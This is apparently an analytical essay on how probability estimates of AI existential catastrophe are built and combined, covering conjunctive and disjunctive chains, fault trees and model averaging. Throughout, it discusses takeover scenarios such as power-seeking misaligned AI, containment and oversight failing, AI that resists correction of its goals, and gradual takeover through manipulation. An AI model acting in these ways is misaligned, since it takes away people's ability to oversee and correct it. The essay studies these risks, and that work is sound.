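Carlsmith's figures imply a 13% chance that APS systems become feasible without strong incentives to build them. Such worlds would double his estimate only if about 40% of them ended in catastrophe, compared with about 10% of the worlds where the incentives are strong. The two criticisms also weaken each other, because the more likely the incentives are, the less probability is left for catastrophes without them. The incentives premise cannot explain much of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69%.

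### Bad conditioning or a different structure?

The probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, and every stage happens) + P(catastrophe, but some stage does not happen).

A product of stages estimates only the first part. The forecaster will get that part wrong if she misjudges the conditional probabilities or avoids high numbers, and she can look for the error by merging, splitting or reordering the stages. If two ways of dividing the same event into stages give her 5% and 12%, at least one is wrong. Taking a weighted average would treat a contradiction in her estimates as uncertainty about the world.

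The second part depends on which conditions catastrophe requires, and two people can disagree about that even if both condition perfectly. The multiplication rule holds whatever the causal structure, and good conditional probabilities already reflect any causes that the stages share. *AI x risk integrating on the shoulders of giants* therefore goes too far when it objects that multiplying a chain of probabilities assumes a single path of cause and effect. But the product does leave out routes to catastrophe that don't pass through every stage.

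Carlsmith thinks few catastrophes of this kind would bypass his premises, because almost any AI takeover would involve a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. He sees the main exceptions as takeovers in worlds where the incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy and people fail at it anyway. He doubts that these make up as much as half of the risk, so the full figure would stay below about 10%. Someone who thinks most takeovers would happen in such worlds needs a different list of stages. A forecaster who cannot tell which view is right has a reason to give each list some weight.

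## Which other structures have been proposed?

Suppose a model lists six conditions, each with an 80% probability if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the six are things that must go wrong before a catastrophe can happen, the probability of catastrophe is 26%. If they are things that must go right for humanity to survive, the probability of survival is 26% and the probability of catastrophe is 74%.

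The first model is conjunctive for catastrophe, while the second is conjunctive for survival and therefore disjunctive for catastrophe, since a single failure is enough to cause it. The forum page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's six premises as its example of a conjunctive model of AI risk and Nate Soares's view as its example of a disjunctive one.

### Soares's list of what must go right

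Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (July 2022) argues that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival requires everything to go right. He was responding to readers who could not see how anyone could be so sure of disaster, because they thought it would happen only if events unfolded in one particular way. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

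His list has sixteen main conditions under three headings. The world has to be in a state where somebody can use AI to end the danger. For instance, a leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe, which probably requires either no close rivals for several years or rivals that are all careful and friendly. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and do much of the work before they have a real AGI to study. The developer also has to be well run. Its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

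A list this long can make doom look too likely. Sixteen conditions at 90% each multiply to 19%, and at 50% each to less than 1 in 65,000. Soares expected this objection and accepted that the conditions are correlated. A society that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will handle AI very competently, and that each condition has a 98% chance of holding if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The chance of survival is then about 7%, nearly all of it from cases where humanity is competent. A forecaster who ignored the correlation between conditions would give each one its average probability, about 55%, and put the chance of survival below 0.01%. Adding more conditions would hardly lower the 7% if a competent society could be relied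 on to meet those too. Soares's estimate therefore depends much more on his low opinion of humanity's competence, for which he cites the American government's response to Covid-19, than on the number of conditions he lists.

Soares calls the list a toy model and concedes that some conditions can make up for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might save a badly run developer. One commenter complained that the list leaves out the premise that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, on which everything else depends. In Soares's structure every failure is fatal, so anyone who doubts that premise has to add a chance of survival after each failure.

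Soares had given a shorter example in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and deal with it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said were not his own, gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether survival requires all three conditions, and that nobody should be certain it does. If humanity still had a 20% chance of surviving when one or more conditions were missing, its overall chance would rise to 38%.

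Including omitted routes would lower Soares's probability of catastrophe but raise Carlsmith's, because Soares multiplies the probabilities of things that must go right, which leaves out some of the ways to survive.

Eli Lifland defended a related view in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He would ask how humanity could reach a stable state in which nobody goes on to deploy an AI system that takes over, much as a good player of a strategy board game thinks about which positions would make winning likely. He thinks Carlsmith's wording leads readers to imagine one or a few dangerous systems and to forget how many developers would have to avoid building one. His own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%.

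Carlsmith answered that the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future is a much broader question. People could miss that future by misusing obedient AI, by settling for something mediocre, or through a disaster unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that such risks lay outside Carlsmith's project but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Soares's list also mixes in the broader question, because it partly describes what someone would need to use AI to make things good. Failing to do so means that AI has ruined the world only if every other future also ends in ruin, which Soares more or less believes.

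### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but their model has the opposite logical form from Soares's. They describe four ways for humanity to survive, any one of which is enough:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
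- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

The authors compare these to the layers in the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only when something gets through every layer. Write T, C, A and O for the success of the four layers, and ¬ for "not". Then

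P(destruction) = P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A).

Like Carlsmith's six premises, the structure proposed in "AI Survival Stories" makes catastrophe depend on several conditions all holding. But it describes how humanity might survive rather than how it might be destroyed, which changes which side seems to bear the burden of proof. "AI Survival Stories" argues that sceptics about AI risk should have to explain how humanity will survive.

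They work through several sets of probabilities for imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
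| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and report a probability of destruction of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, the probability that all four layers fail when each has a 75% chance of failing (0.75⁴).

Cappelen and colleagues raise problems for each layer and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Companies are putting enormous effort into making AI more capable, and even AI no cleverer than people could be dangerous in large enough numbers. A ban would have to hold everywhere, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources, and if some of them ignored us, developers would build others that were more useful. Oversight relies on people and devices that sometimes fail. To keep the total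 risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed if neither plateau occurs.

This argument is much stronger because the question is whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years. A shortage of training data might delay powerful AI by decades, but it is hard to see it lasting for millennia, and a ban that held for a century would still have failed. Both plateaus deserve much higher odds in an estimate for 2070.

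Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* disputes the case against alignment. Svarc argues that nation-states favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but that this alone gives us little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Similarly, an AI system may want some power without wanting ever more of it at any cost. Svarc also objects to a list of nearly 100 alignment failures that the paper Svarc criticises uses against a common training method, because half of them are older than the method.

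Svarc argues only that the objections do not rule out a high probability of successful alignment, not that alignment will succeed. This is enough to cast doubt on the 5% figure, because if the alignment fan raises her probability of success from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, her total falls from 21.6% to 4.3%.

### Does the failure of one layer weaken the next?

Grossi accepts the formula but doubts the 6.25% it gives when someone with no opinion assigns 50% to every layer. In an ordinary Swiss cheese model, each layer works whether or not the others are in place. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a government could close its borders, a household could send only one person shopping, and an individual could wash his hands. Alignment and oversight are not separate in this way, because people will probably rely on AI to oversee AI.

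Suppose that oversight can work either through aligned AI or by some method that does without it. A person with no opinion gives oversight a 50% chance and divides this equally between the two. Once alignment has failed, the half that depends on aligned AI is gone, which leaves a 25% chance that oversight works and a 75% chance that it fails. The probability of doom becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

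Grossi then adds a third method of oversight, a ban on research into powerful AI. By the time the oversight layer matters, this has failed too. With only one of three equally likely methods left, oversight has a 16.7% chance, and the total rises to 10.4%. (Grossi calls the first step, from 6.25% to 9.4%, an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

This criticism applies to careless inputs, not to the model. Cappelen and colleagues define their 50% as the chance that oversight works after everything else has failed. Anyone who chose a number using that definition has already allowed for the loss of aligned AI and should not reduce the number again. But people may well pick a number for oversight in general, in which case Grossi's correction goes in the right direction.

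Its size is harder to defend. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would guarantee successful oversight. If alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance, this assumption leaves no chance that oversight succeeds when alignment fails, and the probability of doom is 12.5%. The totals all depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Grossi admits that this principle is controversial. It gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities, and Grossi also discusses ways to survive that nobody has listed.

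### Fault trees

A disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Engineers represent combinations like this with a fault tree, a diagram that puts the accident at the top and connects it to possible causes below through logic gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all the causes beneath it occur, while an OR gate needs just one. Analysts have used fault trees to study nuclear power plants and the risk of nuclear war.

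Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree for AI. The event at the top is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that came about when an AI repeatedly improved itself or built better successors. Six conditions must all hold:

1. AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
2. People build an AI capable of starting the process.
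3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

At this level the tree is a conjunctive chain like Carlsmith's, with the OR gates lower down. For example, the AI that starts the process could have a new design, be a computer emulation of a human brain, or be something else. Emulation in turn requires people to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model, and run the model. Extra detail can therefore raise the total by adding an item under an OR gate, or lower it by adding one under an AND gate.

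It is easy to confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they say that both must fail. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, containment fails 75% of the time on the first reading and 25% on the second. The second reading makes more sense, because either safeguard alone would prevent the AI from gaining its advantage.

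In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum mark two places with an "AND/OR?" gate because they don't choose between the two structures. The first concerns how developers might make an AI's goals safe, which they could do with measures they build in before launch or measures they take while it improves itself. One set might be enough, or safety might need both. The second concerns the measures before launch, which include giving the AI safe goals, keeping its goals stable, leaving it open to further training, and anything else that might help. It is unclear whether one of these is enough or all four are necessary.

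They give no probabilities, since they consider the values too uncertain. But suppose that each of the four measures before launch has a 50% chance of failing, that the measures during self-improvement as a group also have a 50% chance, and that all these failures are independent. The probability that the attempt at safe goals fails is then:

| | One measure before launch is enough | All four are needed |
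|---|---|---|
| Safety needs either set of measures | 3% | 47% |
| Safety needs both sets | 53% | 97% |

Every cell uses the same inputs. Barrett and Baum suggest working out each combination of gates and perhaps giving each a probability. They present the tree as a first version, based on earlier writing about superintelligence, and expect later research to change it.

### A formula with two routes

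The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a much smaller mixed structure. It has four inputs:

- p₁, the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people;
- p₂, the probability that it then takes over the important decisions;
- p₃, the probability that its goals are misaligned when it does;
- p₄, the probability that an AI with good goals is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals if they later turn out to be wrong.

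Doom requires the first two, followed by either of the others:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting, because the second route applies only to an AI that was aligned at first. For example, an AI might run the economy well for decades while some pollutant builds up, then resist any change to its objective when people discover the danger.

With all four inputs at 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Four survival layers at 50% each give 6.25%. The two-route total is three times as large because the last two inputs in that model are alternatives instead of further obstacles.

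The formula probably overstates the probability of the second route. Growiec and Prettner describe this route as requiring both an AI that cannot be corrected and a change that makes correction necessary, but the formula includes only the first condition. If there is a 50% chance that correction ever becomes necessary, the route contributes about 3% and the total falls to 16%. The formula also assumes that misalignment after a takeover always leads to doom, and that AI cannot cause doom without a takeover. Growiec and Prettner say they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they regard the full risk as higher.

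They choose inputs that make the formula match published estimates of doom ranging from under 0.01% to over 95%, but warn that these inputs are their own illustrations. The match is not evidence for the structure, because a formula with four adjustable numbers can reproduce any total. Several quite different sets of inputs give about 20%, for example.

### Totals for different events

The structures above also estimate different events, a problem that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes in figures for "doom" generally.

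| Model | Outcome | Period | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power in unintended ways | By 2070 | Deliberate misuse |
| Soares | Ruin from misaligned AI | Our lifetimes | Deliberate misuse |
| Cappelen and colleagues | AI causes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices | A few thousand years | AI rule that leaves people free in their own lives |
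| Barrett and Baum | Major global catastrophe from self-improving superintelligence | None given | Loss of control by itself |
| Growiec and Prettner | Extinction or permanent disempowerment after an AI takeover | Left open | Accidents and deliberate misuse |

Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates can be compared fairly directly, because Soares also put his own numbers into Carlsmith's premises for 2070. The 6.25% and 19% figures show the result each structure gives for four noncommittal inputs, but they are not directly comparable as estimates, because only the survival-stories model covers terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity.

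Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject using a single product of probabilities to cover every route to catastrophe. They separate extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. An argument that AI would cause extinction needs a step showing why scattered groups of survivors could not recover. Disempowerment needs no such step, because it could happen gradually in a prosperous world as people hand over more and more decisions. The two outcomes therefore need different lists of stages, even if the same AI systems could cause both.

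A forecaster can often convert one total into another, though this takes further estimates. For example, the alignment fan's total of 21.6% is about four times Carlsmith's 5.1%. If she thinks a quarter of her risk falls before 2070, that leaves 5.4%. If a third of that comes from deliberate misuse, excluding it leaves 3.6%. She must then add the futures in which AI permanently rules but leaves people free in their private lives, because Carlsmith would count most of these as catastrophes and her model does not. If she gives them 2%, her estimate for Carlsmith's event is 5.6%, close to Carlsmith's own.

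## How are several structures combined into one probability?

Suppose a forecaster has three structures for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A chain like Carlsmith's gives 5%. A structure in which some stages are obstacles to catastrophe and others are alternative routes to it gives 20%. A list of six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe, each with an 80% chance, gives 74%. She can't rule out any of the three, and she wants one probability that reflects her doubt about which structure fits the world.

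### The mixture formula

Write C for the catastrophe, and M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the claims that the first, second or third structure is the adequate one. If exactly one of these claims is true, every future with a catastrophe falls into exactly one of three groups, so the probabilities of the groups add up:

P(C) = P(C and M₁) + P(C and M₂) + P(C and M₃)

By the multiplication rule, each term is the probability that a model is right times the probability of catastrophe if it is:

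P(C) = P(M₁) × P(C | M₁) + P(M₂) × P(C | M₂) + P(M₃) × P(C | M₃)

This is the law of total probability. P(M₁), P(M₂) and P(M₃) are the model weights, and the weighted average is called a mixture. Suppose the forecaster's weights are 60%, 25% and 15%.

| Structure | Model weight | Probability of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive for catastrophe | 60% | 5% | 3.0 points |
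| Mixed | 25% | 20% | 5.0 points |
| Conjunctive for survival | 15% | 74% | 11.1 points |
| Mixture | 100% | | 19.1% |

More than half of the 19% comes from the third structure, which she trusts least. She gives it only a 15% chance of being right, but catastrophe is very likely if it is. If she learned only that the catastrophe had happened, she would have to raise that 15% to 58%, which is the structure's share of the total.

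Her total therefore depends heavily on the weights. Moving five percentage points of weight from the first structure to the third adds about three and a half points to the total, while doubling the first structure's probability from 5% to 10% adds three.

The formula holds under three conditions. All the models must estimate the same event, so a forecaster cannot combine a figure for 2070 with one for the next thousand years. The models must also be mutually exclusive. Finally, the weights must sum to one, so the forecaster has to add an entry for "none of these" if she thinks all three structures might be wrong.

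P(C | M₃) is the probability of catastrophe supposing that the third structure is right, so a forecaster has to reconsider the stage probabilities under each structure rather than carry them over from one to the next. If survival does take six separate successes, that may be because alignment is hard and many developers could each cause a disaster. In that case, 80% might be too high a probability of success for some of the six.

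A mixture's probability always lies within the range of its components, so this forecaster's total must be between 5% and 74% whatever the weights. If all three structures omit the same route to catastrophe, their average omits it too.

Statisticians call the method Bayesian model averaging. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) presents it as a direct consequence of the laws of probability, provided that the quantity being estimated means the same thing in every model. The review treats uncertainty about parameters the same way, averaging over their possible values within each model before averaging over the models. Ranges on the stage probabilities are therefore used to calculate each structure's probability of catastrophe before the structures are combined.

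In ordinary statistical work, the weights start as a judgement and change as data come in. *Bayesian model averaging* (2015) describes the updated weights as a measure of how strongly the observed data support each model. Nobody has data on past AI catastrophes, so this section takes the forecaster's weights as given.

### Averaging the log odds

She could also average the logarithms of the odds, using the same weights, and convert the result back into a probability. This is a weighted version of the geometric mean of odds that Bates used in his simulation. Her three structures give odds of 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and about 2.8 to 1. Their weighted geometric mean is about 1 to 7, or a probability of 12%.

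Extreme estimates affect the two rules very differently. Suppose she decides that the first structure's 5% should have been 0.05%. The mixture falls from 19% to 16%, while the log-odds average falls from 12% to below 1%. In the mixture, a very low estimate from one structure can remove only that structure's own contribution, and doesn't reduce the risk if that structure is wrong.

This is the right behaviour for rival structures. In 1,000 forecasting problems like hers, the first structure would turn out to be right 600 times, the second 250 times and the third 150 times. Catastrophe would follow in 30, 50 and 111 of these cases, or 191 in all. Anyone who had sold insurance priced on a 12% probability would lose heavily. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mixture on these grounds, for someone who believes that one of several models is roughly correct but doesn't know which.

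The same essay points out that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. For example, if exactly one of three events must happen, three experts might each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be a third, but averaging log odds gives 32.5%, so the three sum to about 97%. A forecaster who averaged log odds separately for extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither could run into this problem. She could rescale the three figures to sum to 100%, but then her probability of extinction would depend on whether anyone had asked about disempowerment as a separate outcome.

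Averaging log odds works better than averaging probabilities when the estimates come from people who have looked at much the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that a plain average of people's probabilities can be a fair compromise but does not combine their information properly. They favour geometric averaging when the opinions rest on shared information, partly because a group should reach the same answer whether its members update on a new fact before or after pooling their opinions. Geometric averaging has this property if everyone agrees how strongly the fact counts, but a plain average with fixed weights usually does not.

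This objection does not apply to a mixture of models, because its weights shift towards the models that made new evidence more likely. Updating the mixture as a whole therefore gives the same answer as updating each model and its weight. A mixture has the same formula as a weighted average of opinions, but each of its weights is the probability that a structure is right, whereas the weight on an opinion usually reflects the person's competence.

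A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation that shows why averaging log odds suits forecasters who share evidence. All the experts watch the same evidence accumulate, but each stops at a random time. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme probabilities. Averaging log odds gives extreme answers more influence, and in the simulation it usually beat averaging the probabilities.

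Results from real forecasters support the same conclusion. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging the log odds gave a Brier score of 0.116, and averaging the probabilities gave 0.122. The Brier score measures error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching from one rule to the other. But these forecasts come from people who follow the same news and try to take everything into account, so we can't infer from them how to average structures that contradict each other. Jaime Sevilla, who defends log odds as the default for pooling people's forecasts, recommends averaging the probabilities when they come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

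Both rules can fail when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers her estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event. Together, the evidence is 9 to 1 against, so the combined probability should be 10%, but both averages give 25%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying opinions instead of averaging them when people hold private information of this kind.

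Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* illustrates the contrast between evidence and models with a coin. Suppose you see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and a friend sees 30 heads in another 100 tosses of the same coin. Together you have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the coin is probably close to fair. A plain average of your two opinions has one peak near 70% heads and another near 30%, with very little probability in between. Geometric averaging puts the peak at 50%, but with only the confidence that 100 tosses in total would justify.

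If the coin instead came from one of two machines, one making coins that land heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, and you don't know which machine made yours, then your distribution for its chance of heads should have two separate peaks. A fair coin is impossible. Rival structures are like the two machines. If either all six safeguards are necessary or any one of them is enough, the forecaster gains nothing by imagining a compromise between the two. If she thinks three of the six might be enough, that is a further structure and needs its own weight.

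A forecaster may need both rules, averaging probabilities and averaging log odds. Carlsmith and Soares read each other's arguments and reached totals of 5% and 69% from the same six premises. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 37% and averaging the log odds gives 26%. The 26% is reasonable if the forecaster regards them as two informed people interpreting shared evidence, and the 37% if she thinks one of them has understood the situation and the other has not. Either way, she has pooled opinions within only one structure, and she still has to mix the result with estimates from structures that neither man used.

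### Logic trees and overlapping models

Earthquake engineers have been averaging rival models since the 1980s to estimate, for example, how likely it is that shaking at the site of a planned building will exceed a certain strength within 50 years. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini explain in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* (2023) that the records often cover only a few centuries, while properly testing a hazard model would take thousands of years of data. Analysts therefore keep several models and arrange them in a logic tree.

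Each fork in the tree is a question on which experts disagree, such as which equation describes how shaking weakens with distance. Each branch is one answer with a weight, and the weights at a fork sum to one. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of one complete model. The final estimate is the weighted sum of all the models' estimates, which is the same mixture formula.

Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that a logic tree's branches can be both mutually exclusive and exhaustive in practice. Zanetti and colleagues describe how the two requirements conflict. Two different values of one parameter clearly exclude each other, but it is hard to tell from two models' equations whether the models are really distinct. An analyst who includes only a few very different models is less likely to count the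 same idea twice, but more likely to leave out a good one.

OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, requires users to enter weights that sum to one, but no program can check whether the branches overlap. The manual also points out that an exhaustive set of branches presumes comprehensive knowledge, which nobody can take for granted.

Double counting is a danger for AI estimates because many of them derive from Carlsmith's. Suppose the forecaster gives her three structures equal weight, for a combined probability of 33%. If she then adds Carlsmith's three-premise version, which also gives about 5%, and weights all four equally, the total drops to 26%, though she has learned nothing new. Bates's search found Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that used the same stages. Entering all eleven as separate models would count one structure eleven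 times.

She can avoid this by weighting families of models first and then dividing each family's weight among its members. The two versions of Carlsmith's argument would then share a third of the weight, and the combined probability would stay at 33%. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, likewise say that a model's weight should reflect strong correlation with other models as well as confidence in the model. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), the weights in Bayesian model averaging, the standard formula, don't account for correlations between the models' forecasts.

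Overlap can also mean that two models are both right. Suppose one model gives a 5% chance of a sudden AI takeover, and another gives a 10% chance that people gradually hand over control until they can't get it back. A forecaster can accept both models because they describe separate routes to catastrophe. Averaging them equally gives 7.5%, which is less than the probability of the second route alone. If the two routes are independent, the correct total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Forecasters should therefore check whether two models could both be true before averaging them and, if so, combine them into a single structure in which either route can lead to catastrophe.

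A more basic objection is that no model is ever true, so a weight cannot be the probability that a model is true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that a weight is the probability that a model is better than the others under consideration. Exactly one model must be the best, so the weights still behave like probabilities.

Interpreting each weight as the probability that a model is the best of the set makes the weights usable, but the formula also needs the probability of catastrophe if that model is the best. The model's own output is a good substitute for this probability only if the best model is also a good one. The best of three poor models may still give a badly wrong answer. The forecaster should therefore read "adequate" in the definition of a model weight as a standard that every model in the set could fail to meet.

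Marzocchi and colleagues object to the average itself. In their example, Tim has two coins that land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom has three that land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks one of the boys at random and then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%. If the boy and coin are picked again before every toss, 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But in a logic tree, they argue, the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, so the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. They conclude that the average has no special standing and that analysts should describe the whole spread.

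This matters to engineers, who can compare a hazard model with how often the ground shakes over many years. It matters less for an event that can happen only once. For a single bet, the average is the right figure to use, as in the two-coin game that Bates's critic described. The spread is still worth reporting because it shows how far the forecaster's probability could move if she learned which structure was right. In the three-structure example, her probability could become 5%, 20% or 74%.

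### The Analytica model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) has tried to build a tool for this kind of averaging. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* introduced the project's 2023 model, which runs in Analytica, a program that displays a calculation as a diagram of linked variables. The team aimed to evaluate several conflicting models of AI risk, treat them as competing experts, and arrive at one balanced assessment.

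Users start from Carlsmith's chain of six premises and set a probability for each with a slider, and the tool multiplies the probabilities. They can also load the answers of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median overall probability is 9.15%, nearly twice Carlsmith's own. A few reviewers have no overall probability because they were reluctant to accept his breakdown into six premises. The comparison therefore leaves out the people with the strongest doubts about the structure, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the numbers.

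The tool represents that disagreement with a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities. For each premise, it converts the reviewers' answers to log odds and fits a bell curve to them. It then draws a value for each premise independently and multiplies the six, as Bates's simulation did. About half of the products are below 1%, roughly a tenth are above 15%, and about one in twenty are above 27%.

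The MTAIR team interprets these figures as the chance that an expert would reach a given conclusion. On this interpretation, an expert would be as likely as not to put the risk below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the actual reviewers' median of 9.15%. Much of the difference is probably because the answers are drawn independently, which ignores how each reviewer's answers are related.

Like Bates's critics, the team saw that a low median is not reassuring. With Carlsmith's numbers, widening the distributions lowers the median total from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. The team also noticed that the effect reverses if the structure does. When survival requires solving six problems, wider distributions lower the median chance of survival and so raise the median risk. If a forecaster combined medians, the estimates from her two structures would move further apart as she became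 less certain about the stages. The mixture formula uses means, which avoids this problem.

The team supplemented the chain with what it calls outside views, which are assessments of a prediction based on similar cases. One is the argument that AI would be like a new species and might displace humans as humans have displaced other animals. Others are that past predictions of doom have a poor record, that long-range forecasts and forecasts about revolutionary technologies are unreliable, and that it would be surprising to live in the most important century in history. The user expresses these considerations as probabilities of catastrophe and decides how much weight to give them. For example, if the chain gives 9% and the outside view gives 1%, the weighted average is 7% when the chain counts three times as much and 5% when they count equally. The tool has no official total because the result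 depends on what each user enters.

These outside views fit badly into a mixture. The failure of most past predictions of doom is compatible with Carlsmith's account of how a catastrophe would happen, so it is better treated as a reason to trust his chain less, or to lower some of its probabilities, than as a rival to it. The comparison with a new species overlaps with the chain, since Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment already relies on the idea that more capable systems could take control. The team warned against counting the arguments on each side, because their assumptions overlap so much, and doubted that anyone could merge inside and outside views in any deep way.

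Calling the models experts also makes the choice between the two averaging rules less clear because, unlike experts, mutually exclusive structures cannot share evidence, learn from one another or all be partly right.

A larger limitation of the 2023 model is that Carlsmith's was its only detailed structure. The team wrote that people should be uncertain whether survival is conjunctive, and it named several structures that could be added. One came from a report called *Three Pillars for Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, in which success requires good alignment techniques, good deployment decisions, and coordination. Another was a shorter version of Carlsmith's chain, which should share the original's weight because it is a variant of the same model. Until the tool includes a substantially different structure, most of the disagreement it displays is uncertainty about parameters rather than structure.

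A member of the project later took the model to a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. The participants tried out takeover scenarios and found that some fitted the stages poorly. An AI that gained control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never pass through a distinct stage of causing a trillion dollars of damage. They also thought that the premise about alignment difficulty combined very different worlds, including some where careful developers have safe systems that can help with defence while reckless competitors deploy dangerous ones, and others where every advanced system is dangerous. Anyone estimating the later premises has to average over these worlds mentally.

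The participants wanted to give the outside view as much weight as the chain, which was more than the tool gave it by default. They thought the structure of Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism, because it assumes that any one of several lucky breaks is enough for survival. They also thought that a model in which survival requires everything to go right would lean just as far towards pessimism, so they wanted to balance the two structures.

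A forecaster might get 9% from Carlsmith's premises and 74% from a list of conditions for survival. Switching from the first structure to the second would multiply her estimate by about eight. If she took a weighted average instead, giving the second structure a weight of 20% would bring her estimate to 22%. A weight of 5% would bring it to 12%, and a weight of 40% to 35%.

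## What do scenarios outside the model add?

No choice of weights can bring a route to catastrophe into a forecaster's total if all her structures leave it out.

A stepwise model can omit some routes to catastrophe, and it can be wrong about the routes it includes. These problems need different corrections, although forecasters often treat them as one. Adding an omitted route can only raise the total probability, while correcting an error in an included route can raise or lower it.

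### Omitted routes

Carlsmith's 5.1% is a lower bound only if his six probabilities are right. A reader who thinks one of them is too high can still reach an estimate below 5%, even after including catastrophes in which a premise is false.

In a footnote, Carlsmith gives two examples of omitted routes besides the dangerous system that someone builds out of scientific curiosity. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous APS system that never looked attractive to deploy, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He allows a percentage point or two for such cases and admits that this figure is especially unprincipled.

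The allowance is easier to judge as a conditional probability. By Carlsmith's numbers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, so the allowance depends on a judgement about the great majority of possible futures. Adding one or two points means giving catastrophe a 1% to 2% chance in those futures. This fits his remark that he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that a premise was false. But someone who put that chance at 5% would add almost five points and nearly double the total.

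The estimate doesn't cover catastrophes outside its definition, such as a tyranny that relies on obedient AI, or misaligned AI that does damage without seeking power. An estimate of the total risk from AI would have to add these, which can only raise the figure.

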